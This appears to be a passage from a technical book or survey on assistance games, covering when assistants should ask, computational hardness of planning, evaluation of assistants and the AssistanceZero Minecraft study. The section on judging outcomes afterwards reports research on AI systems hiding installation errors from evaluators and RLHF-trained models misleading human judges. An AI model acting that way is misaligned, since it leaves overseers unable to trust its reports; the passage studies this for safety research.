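Acting can serve as a query if the user can correct the result. Suppose the assistant is drafting a letter instead of shredding papers. It has a 0.7 chance of getting the letter right, a correct letter is worth 10, and having to correct a wrong one reduces that value by 3. Drafting at once is worth 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 9.1, which beats the 8 from asking first. Nobody can correct a shredded document, so asking before shredding keeps its value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer with conversations in which users could correct it. In tests with a small Llama model, allowing corrections lowered the total number of questions and corrections for the REVOIR method and raised it for every other method.

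Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models that had no explicit rule for when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions when it was allowed to reason for longer, and other models showed similar trends. The faster machine in the office example also asks less, but it stops because it has found θ, whereas longer reasoning can't recover what a user meant if the conversation leaves it open. The models' answers improved only slightly and inconsistently with longer reasoning. The researchers suspect that the models used the extra reasoning to formulate a better answer, not to consider whether to ask.

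Language models played the users in these experiments. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say tests with real users are an important next step. The models deciding when to ask were also mostly small, and larger ones may be better at it. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it prepares for another.

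### Questions that people can answer

The value of a query also depends on how well the person can answer it. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 0.5 compares two filing systems whose values differ by 0.2. The owner picks the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time, so the assistant learns almost nothing from the answer.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Biyik, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found that volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, often showed people two robot movements that they could barely tell apart. The method is designed to rule out as many possible reward functions as it can with each answer. Choosing questions by information gain worked better, because an answer that the person would give almost at random carries little information. The robots learned faster in simulation, and users reported that the questions were easier. So information gain is a useful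 standard for comparing questions about the same task, even though it doesn't account for what the answers are for.

The assistant can also make a question easier to answer by explaining it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people teaching a robot convey some aspects of a task better than others. Their robot identifies the aspects it learned badly, asks about those, and tells the person what to pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, these targeted questions outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot recover the person's reward function, and each made the other more effective.

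### Proposals that are hard to evaluate

People often have to judge a whole plan. An assistant might propose a complete new filing system, and the owner might reject it because it is bad or because checking it would take all afternoon. An assistant that doesn't allow for the second reason will draw the wrong conclusion about what the owner wants. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, build both reasons into a model of how people respond:

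P(accept) = σ(κ × [ΔV − ρ × g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for the person, and d is how far it departs from the current state. The function g(d) is the burden of evaluating the proposal, which grows with d. The parameter ρ measures how heavily that burden weighs on this person, and κ measures how decisively the person responds. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to Boltzmann-rational choice between accepting and rejecting.

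Zhu and colleagues derive the formula from a theory of bounded rationality in which people have a default response and need mental effort to depart from it. They assume that the larger a proposed change is, the more the default leans towards rejecting it. They cite evidence that people's bias towards the status quo grows with the size of a change.

The assistant knows neither the person's preferences nor ρ, and each response is evidence about both. Zhu and colleagues asked which proposals reveal the most about ρ. They measured this with Fisher information, which is higher the more sharply the probabilities of the possible responses depend on the parameter:

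information about ρ = κ² × g(d)² × p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the person accepts. A tiny proposal reveals little because it takes almost no effort to evaluate, whatever ρ is. A huge one reveals little because the person is almost certain to reject it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a case in which ΔV = d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. It gives the following values:

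| Distance of the proposal | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.3 |

The person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2, but the response is about three times as informative at a distance of 3, where the person will probably say no. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a slightly longer distance hardly reduces it. The same change increases the factor g(d)², so the response becomes more informative. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal about ρ is always one that the person is more likely to reject than to accept, provided that the burden grows without limit and the proposal's benefit grows more slowly than the burden.

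This does not mean that an assistant should seek rejections, because the information is only about ρ, and knowing ρ helps only if it leads to better proposals later. Zhu and colleagues therefore choose proposals with a program, PROSE-PLAN, instead of the formula. For each possible proposal, PROSE-PLAN computes the updated beliefs after an acceptance and after a rejection, and finds the best next proposal in each case. It then makes the proposal with the highest expected score after both steps.

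The program was tested on simulated people. In the main task, a corridor of two stages leads to four branches of four stages each, and the person wants to reach the end of one particular branch. The assistant can make five proposals, each naming any stage. In the condition with burdensome evaluation, ρ was 0.30 and the burden was the square of the distance.

The end of the right branch is six stages from the start. Proposing it directly gains 9.5 but carries a burden of 0.30 × 36 = 10.8, so the person accepts with a probability of about 0.21. The person would accept a proposal to go to the end of the corridor first with a probability of 0.57, and from there would accept the end of the right branch with a probability of 0.96. A program that learned about the same three parameters but considered only the next response kept proposing stages at the far end. It succeeded in 21.5 per cent of 200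 runs, compared with 51.5 per cent for PROSE-PLAN. A program that proposed whatever had the highest expected value, and treated every rejection as evidence about preferences, never succeeded. A two-step planner with full knowledge of the person succeeded in 99 per cent of runs.

PROSE-PLAN had no advantage when proposals were easier to evaluate. At a ρ of 0.18, the simpler programs did at least as well.

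Zhu and colleagues designed a smaller task to check whether planning to learn explained the gain. The assistant could make two proposals, and there were two possible goals. It could propose a goal immediately, or first propose an intermediate step that was worth little but would show which goal the person preferred. PROSE-PLAN always proposed the intermediate step first and reached the preferred goal in 81.5 per cent of runs. Two other programs never proposed the intermediate step. One considered only the next response and reached the preferred goal in 55 per cent of runs. The other looked two proposals ahead but did not account for what it would learn from the first response, and it succeeded in 55.5 per cent.

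In the corridor, however, the program that did not plan for future learning succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, against 51.5 per cent for PROSE-PLAN. It still updated its beliefs after each response. Zhu and colleagues explain that proposals in the corridor produce informative responses anyway, so planning for them is partly redundant. That could explain a tie, but not a 25-point deficit. PROSE-PLAN may have done worse because it looks only two proposals ahead in a task that allows five, which could distort its estimate of a response's value. Of these two programs, bounded optimality favours PROSE-PLAN in the smaller task and the other in the corridor.

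## How hard optimal assistance is to compute, and what approximation costs

Zhu and colleagues could tell which of their programs did best in the corridor because they had only a few to compare. Bounded optimality requires the best of all the programs the machine can run. That set is finite, so a best program always exists, but a designer cannot find it by testing them all. There are far too many, and scoring even one exactly means averaging over every history it could produce.

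A program that is hard to find can still be easy to run, even on a very slow machine. A designer can search for months on a large computer and install the result on a small one. In the office-supplies game, deriving the optimal pair of policies takes some algebra, but the assistant's policy is a rule that fits in one sentence.

### From two players to one planner

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Efficient algorithms exist for sequential decision problems in which the agent sees the full state. Solving POMDPs, in which the agent does not see the full state, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm for such problems exists, though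 nobody has proved that none exists.

The problem is harder still with several agents. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied agents that share a reward but make separate observations. They proved that no efficient algorithm exists for two or more such agents, and the computation time probably grows as an exponential of an exponential in the worst case. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the added difficulty to the lack of a common belief. A single agent can summarise all it has seen as a probability for each possible state, but two agents that have seen different things share no such summary, so each must allow for everything the other may have seen.

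An assistance game is formally a problem of this kind, because the person sees θ and the assistant does not. But they both see everything else, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees the world state and both players' actions but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The person then takes the action listed for their own θ. The state of this POMDP consists only of the world state and θ, so the assistant needs to remember nothing about the past except its posterior over θ.

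The difficulty is the number of rules. A person in the office-supplies game has three possible actions, so if θ can take ten values there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Each can go with any of the assistant's three actions, which gives the coordinator 177,147 options at a single step. With twenty values of θ, it has more than ten billion. In general, the number is

(number of the person's actions)^(number of values of θ) × (number of the assistant's actions).

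Asymptotic bounded optimality allows for a machine that is faster by a constant factor, but this helps little against exponential growth. A machine a thousand times faster could handle about six more values of θ.

An assistant that only needs a best response to a fixed model of the person can avoid the rules but still faces a POMDP. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) explains that POMDPs are hard because the right action may depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Planning with beliefs instead of histories leads to a similar problem. If the assistant rounds its probabilities to whole percentages, it has 101 possible beliefs about two objectives but more than four trillion about ten.

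Even a nearly optimal policy can be hard to compute. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum for every POMDP, unless every problem in PSPACE has an efficient algorithm.

These results do not prove that assistance games are as hard as POMDPs. The reduction shows that any method for solving POMDPs can also solve assistance games, but it does not show the converse. Assistance games have features that general POMDPs lack, such as a visible world state and, in the original version, a θ that never changes.

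Planning is easier when each observation reveals enough about the hidden state. Dobson and colleagues give a near-optimal planning algorithm for POMDPs in which a guess based on the latest observation alone identifies the hidden state with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. If ρ is fixed, the algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. However, the exponent in their bound is proportional to 1/ρ, and ρ is small when a person has few actions and many possible objectives. With four actions and a hundred objectives, no method of guessing can give every objective more than a 4 per cent chance of being identified, so the exponent is at least 25 times as large as it would be if ρ were 1.

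### Planning without the person's rules

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a way to plan for both players without searching through the person's rules. The standard method for solving a POMDP starts at the last step and works backwards. It builds plans, each with an action to take now and a further plan for each possible observation, and records each plan's value in each state.

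In an assistance game the state includes θ. Once the planner has fixed a plan for the assistant, its records therefore show what each of the person's actions would lead to under each θ. A rational person will choose the best one, so the planner can ignore all the rules that tell the person to do something else. The value of a plan becomes

value of plan in s = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of [expected value, in the next state, of the plan that follows a_H],

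where s is the world state together with θ, a_H is the person's action and γ is the discount factor. The planner now chooses only among the assistant's own actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. In the office-supplies example with ten values of θ, the planner has three options per step instead of 177,147.

The test was a cooking task in which the assistant does not know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, making it about 3,500 times faster. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one handled six in about 0.3 seconds.

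The method also works for people who make mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum over the person's actions with an average, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each action. The person may be Boltzmann-rational or err in some other way, as long as these probabilities depend only on what the actions are worth.

Much of the difficulty remains, because the number of plans still grows very quickly with the number of steps. With three actions for each player, there are 3 plans for the last step, 81 for the last two, about 1.6 million for the last three and about 10¹⁹ for the last four. The planner can discard plans that are never best, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes this kind of planning as still too demanding for an assistant to do while it works.

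### A guaranteed share of the best score

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and four Berkeley co-authors, including Russell, shows that assistance is itself computationally hard. It also gives efficient algorithms that guarantee the largest share of the best possible score that any efficient algorithm can guarantee.

The game lasts for T rounds, each with its own θ, and the assistant responds after it has seen the person's action. It observes the reward, a number between 0 and 1, but not θ, so it does not learn what another response would have earned. The regret for a fraction α is

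α-assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward obtained).

If this regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round ends up at least α times what the best pair would have earned.

A small example shows why the best pair is hard to find. An office owner has six equally likely wishes but can signal only by ringing a bell once or twice. The assistant can prepare one of three folders. Folder A satisfies wishes 1, 2 and 3, folder B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and folder C satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The assistant assigns one folder to each signal, so the owner effectively chooses between two folders. The best two are A and B, which together satisfy all six wishes.

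A designer who starts with the single most useful folder will pick C. Adding A then satisfies one more wish, for five out of six. The players can also get stuck at five. Suppose one ring means C and two rings mean A, and the owner rings twice for wish 1 and once for every other wish. The owner cannot do better with this menu. After one ring, C satisfies four of the five possible wishes and B only three, so the assistant has no reason to change either. Each player's best response is easy to compute in this game, but finding the best pair is hard.

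With three folders, a designer can try every menu. With a hundred folders and twenty signals, there are more than 10²⁰ menus, but the designer can build a good one item by item because a further item adds less when the menu already offers more. If signals affect the reward only by informing the assistant, adding the most useful item each time guarantees at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best score with k signals. This is 75 per cent for two signals and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as the number grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee the same 63 per cent when the person's actions also affect the reward. Their method solves an easier problem that allows fractions of menu items, then rounds the answer to a real menu.

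The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more starts from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is NP-hard. Any maximum coverage problem can be translated into an assistance game like the one with the bell, with elements as wishes, sets as folders and k signals. An efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee would therefore imply that RP = NP, meaning that efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Few computer scientists believe this.

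### How the players learn, and how long it takes

Both players must also learn to coordinate. The person runs the central planner described earlier and plays the human half of its current plan. The assistant keeps a separate learning program for each action the person might take, and each program learns from experience which response to that action yields the most reward. The assistant has to relearn whenever the plan changes, so the planner changes it as rarely as it can, and the assistant uses programs that adapt quickly.

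The regret then grows as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. It grows only as √T if the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code in which sequences of the person's actions stand for policies of the assistant. This lets the person communicate a new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

Even when regret grows only as √T, learning can take many rounds. If each player has ten actions, the main terms of the regret bounds are about 100 × T^(3/4) without the code and 200 × √T with it, ignoring logarithms and unknown constants. Regret per round would fall below 0.1 after about a trillion rounds without the code and about four million with it. These are upper limits, and actual learning may be much faster. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser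 than necessary.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a real assistant may not meet. The most demanding is that the person runs the planner. No ordinary user does this, so the guarantee does not cover ordinary users.

The guarantee allows θ to change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each θ after seeing the players' earlier behavior, no algorithm could provide it. With three possible wishes and two signals, such an adversary can limit the players to an average of one half per round, while the best fixed pair would have averaged at least two thirds. People's wishes also respond to what an assistant does, and the guarantee then no longer applies, even though people are not adversaries.

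Finally, the assistant sees its reward. In the bell example, it would know whether the folder satisfied the owner. When the reward is human welfare, somebody would have to score every round. Russell and Subramanian's learning algorithm also required such scoring.

### One machine and one environment

A program that achieves 63 per cent of the best joint score is still bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine scores higher. If some do, the guarantee is still useful to a designer. No program can outscore the best pair of policies, so a program with 63 per cent of that pair's score has at least 63 per cent of the bounded-optimal program's.

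The hardness result applies to algorithms that must handle every game, so it does not limit the best program for any single game. For the owner with the bell, that program is "one ring, folder A; two rings, folder B", which needs no planning. For a much larger game, the best menu may be very hard to find, but a program that already contains it is easy to run if the menu fits in memory.

An assistant that faces many different games cannot store a solution to each, so it has to do some of the computing itself. Its score is then an average over the games it faces, and the hard ones may be rare. Lusena and colleagues make the same point about POMDPs, where fast algorithms will come close to the optimum in many cases, although nobody can guarantee that they always will. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) shows that some classes of problems with several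 agents have efficient exact solutions. Worst-case theorems cannot settle whether everyday assistance is mostly easy in this sense, which remains an open question.

### Actions that teach

Optimal pairs of policies often require the person to teach the assistant what they want. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, the person wants either a sandwich, made from meat and bread, or a soup, made from meat, bread and tomatoes. In the optimal pair, the person starts with the tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing at first if they want a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but adding bread or meat wouldn't show which dish the person wants, since both dishes need them. When the person waits, the assistant infers that they want a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have picked tomatoes.

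This works only if the assistant interprets the wait as a message. Most methods for inferring objectives take actions literally, as if the person were working alone. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, compared the two approaches in a kitchen simulation with four recipes. With a Boltzmann-rational person (β = 5), the pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time when the person taught and the assistant expected teaching, but only 46 per cent of the time when the person acted as if alone and the assistant took the actions literally. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, because the person's actions revealed little in either case.

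Planning usually takes more computation when the assistant expects the person to teach, since what an action means depends on how the assistant would respond to it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, identifies a class of games that need little extra computation. In these games, no two objectives share a best teaching action, and the pair can still score as much with teaching as if the assistant had known θ from the start. The assistant then learns θ from a single action, and one round of reasoning about each other gives both players an optimal policy for the whole game.

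Lazarski and Fisac give an algorithm that checks whether a game belongs to this class and, if so, solves it. Its running time is proportional to the number of objectives times the number of actions of each player. But the class is narrow because no two objectives can share a teaching action, so a person needs at least as many actions as there are possible objectives.

### When literal inference takes away control

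In their example, a person and an assistant have stacked one block on another and will each add one more, with the person going first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point, and each misplaced one loses a point.

Suppose the assistant gives the wide shape a probability of b and reads actions literally. A person working alone on the wide shape would always place the block at the side, while someone working on the tall shape could start with either block and would choose the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the assistant therefore believes in the wide shape with probability

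b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25, this comes to 0.4. The tall shape is still more likely, so the assistant puts its block on top, completing it. If the person starts with the top instead, the assistant becomes certain of the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, the assistant builds the tall shape whatever the person does. Modeling the person as more rational does not help, because the formula already describes someone who never makes a mistake.

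Now let the person take the assistant's reaction into account. The person expects the assistant to read actions literally but to respond a little randomly, choosing better responses more often. With b at 0.25 and a Boltzmann parameter of 1 for the assistant, the person's two options have these expected scores:

| What the person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
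| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent between the two starting blocks and starts with the top one. Only someone who wants the wide shape would then start with a block at the side. An assistant that reasons this way becomes certain of the wide shape when it sees a side block, however small b was, and completes that shape. The person loses nothing by teaching the assistant here, since both starting blocks suit the tall shape equally well.

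The assistant becomes that certain only if the person is highly rational. By the same formulas, if the person's β is 1, the assistant's belief in the wide shape rises only to 0.40, and it still builds the tall shape. If β is 5, the belief reaches 0.86, which is high enough that the assistant builds the wide one.

The person loses control only because the literal assistant's model of human behaviour discards part of the message. The assistant is not designed to resist the person, and its prior includes the right answer. In the off-switch game, an assistant stops deferring when it has reason to trust its own judgement more than the person's, but here a shortcut in the inference is enough to make the person lose control. The shortcut also saves very little computation in this case, since the full reasoning involves two shapes and two actions for each player.

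Expecting teaching has a risk of its own, because some people don't teach. If a person wants the tall shape but casually starts at the side, the assistant will build the wide one. When a quarter of people want the wide shape and nobody makes mistakes, the average scores are as follows:

| How the assistant reads actions | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
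| As teaching | 1.25 | 2 |

The assistant that expects teaching has the higher average only if more than a third of people teach. Below that share, bounded optimality favours the literal assistant, although it never gives the wide shape to people who want it. Lazarski and Fisac respond to concerns of this kind by arguing that expecting teaching gives people more control over the outcome, even when the assistant's model of them is inaccurate. In this example, a person who knows the convention can always get either shape from the assistant that expects teaching.

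How many people teach is an empirical question. Malik and colleagues found encouraging signs in a pilot study they call very preliminary, and Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation. A designer can influence how many do by telling users what a block at the side will mean. If enough users act on this, the assistant they can steer will also score higher.

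## Whether a bounded assistant can be evaluated

The choice between a literal assistant and one that expects teaching depended on their average scores. Those scores can be calculated only because the example specifies which shape each person wants. Nobody can calculate them for a real person, so a sceptic may object that the term "bounded-optimal assistant" is meaningless, since nobody could tell whether a program is one.

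### The sceptical argument

The objection has four steps:

1. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher score, V.
2. V is an average of the performance measure U, so finding V requires U.
3. When U is human welfare, nobody can write it down.
4. Therefore nobody can check whether an assistant is bounded-optimal.

Bounded optimality is hard to check even when U is simple, so part of the sceptic's difficulty has nothing to do with human welfare. U for chess is easy to write down, yet Russell and Subramanian could not say which program plays best on an eight-megabyte computer. People evaluate chess programs anyway, by having them play.

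Finding V requires histories to have values, but nobody has to write down a formula for those values beforehand. In the office example, the program that shreds everything scores 10 for nine owners in ten and −10 for the tenth, or 8 on average. If 400 randomly chosen owners score its work, their average score has a roughly 95% chance of falling within about 0.6 of 8.

The third step is plausible for human welfare as a whole, but not for every task an assistant might do. Even for welfare, the designer can write down the substitute measure W, though W is only as good as its prior and its model of the person.

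So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because people can sometimes measure or bound a quantity that they cannot define in advance. Whether they can do so for an assistant depends on which of four methods they use: judging outcomes afterwards, planting a known objective, proving a guarantee for a whole class of objectives, or comparing programs with each other.

### Judging outcomes afterwards

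The owner of some old papers may be unable to write a complete rule for sorting them but still able to look through the boxes and say whether the right papers are there. But people judge what they see and understand, which may differ from what happened. This matters most when developers train a system on such judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting language models to human preferences.

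*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of a system's behaviour. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that it hid the errors from a failed installation or that it never attempted one.

Some invented figures show the effect. Half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, and a failure is worth −5 if the error appears in the log or −8 if the assistant hides it. An evaluator who finds an empty log thinks there is a one in four chance of a hidden failure, so values the log at −2.

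| Program | True score | Score as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −1 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −2 |

The evaluator prefers the worst of the three programs. An evaluator would rate showing errors above hiding them only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5 per cent.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. For any program,

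apparent score = true score + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose training yields the program with the highest apparent score, but the optimal program has a higher true score and looks worse. Apparent score minus true score must then be larger for the trained program. Either the evaluator overestimates the trained program more than the optimal one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. For example, an assistant overjustifies its work if it prints a long log that the person doesn't want, only to prove that it installed something. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

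A designer who knew what evaluators believed could correct for their mistakes. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A designer who knows about this mistake can treat the reward as evidence that people value grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small tests with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the optimal policy, while the corrected method found it three times, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

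Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, a learner may not be able to infer what the evaluator values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the learner can infer from the evaluator's judgements only an average of what success with suppression and success without it are worth. The learner could then wrongly conclude that suppression is valuable in itself.

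*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) continues this work with a more realistic account of belief. Its evaluators judge by features, such as how tidy an office is and how complete its records are. They multiply the value of each feature by how much of it they believe is present, then add the results. A designer who knows these beliefs can recover the evaluator's values if the beliefs vary in enough independent ways. If an owner assumes that tidy offices always have complete records, for instance, the designer can learn from the owner's ratings only what tidiness and records are worth together. The paper is theoretical, and its suggestion that large pretrained models could supply the necessary belief models is preliminary.

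Experiments with people have produced a more contested result. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They asked people to judge output from before and after this training. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

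Evaluators approved of the trained models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although it was hardly more often correct. Their own error rates rose:

| Task | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each question about a story had two possible answers, so an evaluator guessing at random would be wrong half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than that. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with this reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the general one.

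Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training set-up made honest success nearly impossible. It cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was never given the story, so it could reward plausible answers but could not check whether they were correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

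They repeated only one setting, the one with the general reward model. This time they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

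Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading to this degree. It does less to defend human judgement as a test, because people with the passage in front of them accepted most of the wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. The same people, evaluating under the same time limit, would have rated the trained models as improved.

Evaluators judge better when they have more time and more information. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from groups of three to five people who had read the stories without a time limit. *RLHS* (2025) gives evaluators more information by showing them a simulation of what happens after a user follows the system's advice. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on judgements made after the simulation benefited users more than training on immediate judgements, and users remained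 satisfied. But a simulation can be wrong, and the paper notes that a simple one may miss the consequences of long processes with many stages. Evaluators may also lack time, like the owner who could not spend an afternoon checking a proposed filing system.

### Planting a known objective

Researchers can avoid the evaluator's mistakes by choosing θ themselves and hiding it from the assistant, as in the Minecraft building game. The score then depends on what happened, so a failure counts even when the result looks good.

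But researchers can only plant objectives that somebody can write down, and nobody can write down human welfare. Suppose that nine owners in ten have objectives that researchers could plant, and that a bold program scores 9 for these owners and −20 for the rest, while a careful program scores 7 for everyone. The bold program scores two points higher in every test with planted objectives. But across all owners in real offices, it averages 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1, which is lower than the careful program's 7.

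Participants with an assigned goal may also behave differently from people with goals of their own, because the participants know exactly what they are supposed to want and will not change their minds halfway. Someone sorting their own papers may decide what matters only after opening the third box.

### Guarantees for a class of objectives

A designer who can prove that a program does well for every θ in a class doesn't need to know which θ is true. Program d in the office example, which watches the owner before acting, has regret of at most 1 under both θ1 and θ2. The designer can be sure of this without asking the owner anything or assigning any probabilities.

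The guarantee doesn't hold if the owner's true objective is outside the class. Suppose the owner hates being watched, so d scores −20. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this owner. The designer could add the new objective to the class, but a program that must do well for more objectives usually has a weaker guarantee for each.

The class need not describe the evaluator exactly, but it must include the truth about them. Lang and Forré show that a designer can work with an inexact model of the evaluator's beliefs if it "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and judgements that the true model allows. In one of their examples, the evaluator's values are unaffected by certain symmetries. A designer who knows these symmetries can recover the values without knowing which features the evaluator has in mind.

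If an owner keeps doing things that are unlikely under every θ in the class, the designer has reason to look for an objective missing from the class. This test fails when a wrong explanation predicts behaviour as well as the right one, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such explanations exist unless the designer makes further assumptions.

### Comparing programs with each other

A designer choosing between two programs needs to know only which is better. The designer can run both on similar cases and have people judge the results, or have researchers score them against planted objectives. Neither method requires knowing anything about the best possible program.

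People's votes alone may give the wrong ranking, because they don't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. For nine owners in ten, shredding scores 10 and scanning scores 6, while the tenth owner does better with scanning. If shredding scored −50 for the tenth owner instead of −10, it would still win nine votes to one, but its expected score would be 4, below the 5.9 for scanning.

A correct ranking of assistants can also fail to show that the top one is far from the best program its machine could run. If one assistant scores 4 and another scores 5, the second might be the best possible program, or a program nobody has thought of might score 9. The gap has a known limit only when the score has a known maximum. In the office example the maximum is 10, so a program that scores 9 is at most one point short of the best. For a house-building assistant the maximum is a finished house,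 but nobody knows a comparable maximum for human welfare.

### AssistanceZero

The Minecraft assistant described earlier shows how far these methods go in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues built the task on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. The person and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one. The objective θ is one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The houses used in the game came from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, so the planted objectives at least resemble things people have wanted to build.

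Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that improves a policy by trial and error. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see. When the house was hidden, the best of many variants built only 7 per cent of it. The reward was too noisy because it also depended on the person's actions and because a sensible guess about a block could still be wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build very little.

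Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess by simulating possible continuations. AlphaZero has to know the result of every move, whereas the assistant knows neither the goal nor what the person will do next. A neural network therefore reads the history so far and estimates four things:

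- which of the assistant's actions look promising;
- how much reward the players can still expect;
- how likely each kind of block is at each location in the finished house;
- what the person will do next.

To plan, the assistant simulates one of its own actions and a likely response from the person, then calculates the expected reward from its estimates of the house. If it gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. It repeats this along many branches and favours the actions that lead to good results. Training then brings the network's suggested actions closer to the outcome of the search and makes its predictions of the house and the person's actions more accurate.

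The simulated person also had to behave like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant, and compared eight models of human play. Two models that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best of these completed about 41 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people. A method called piKL, which combines imitation with search, predicted actions almost as well and completed 75 per cent. The researchers chose a piKL model to train the final assistant.

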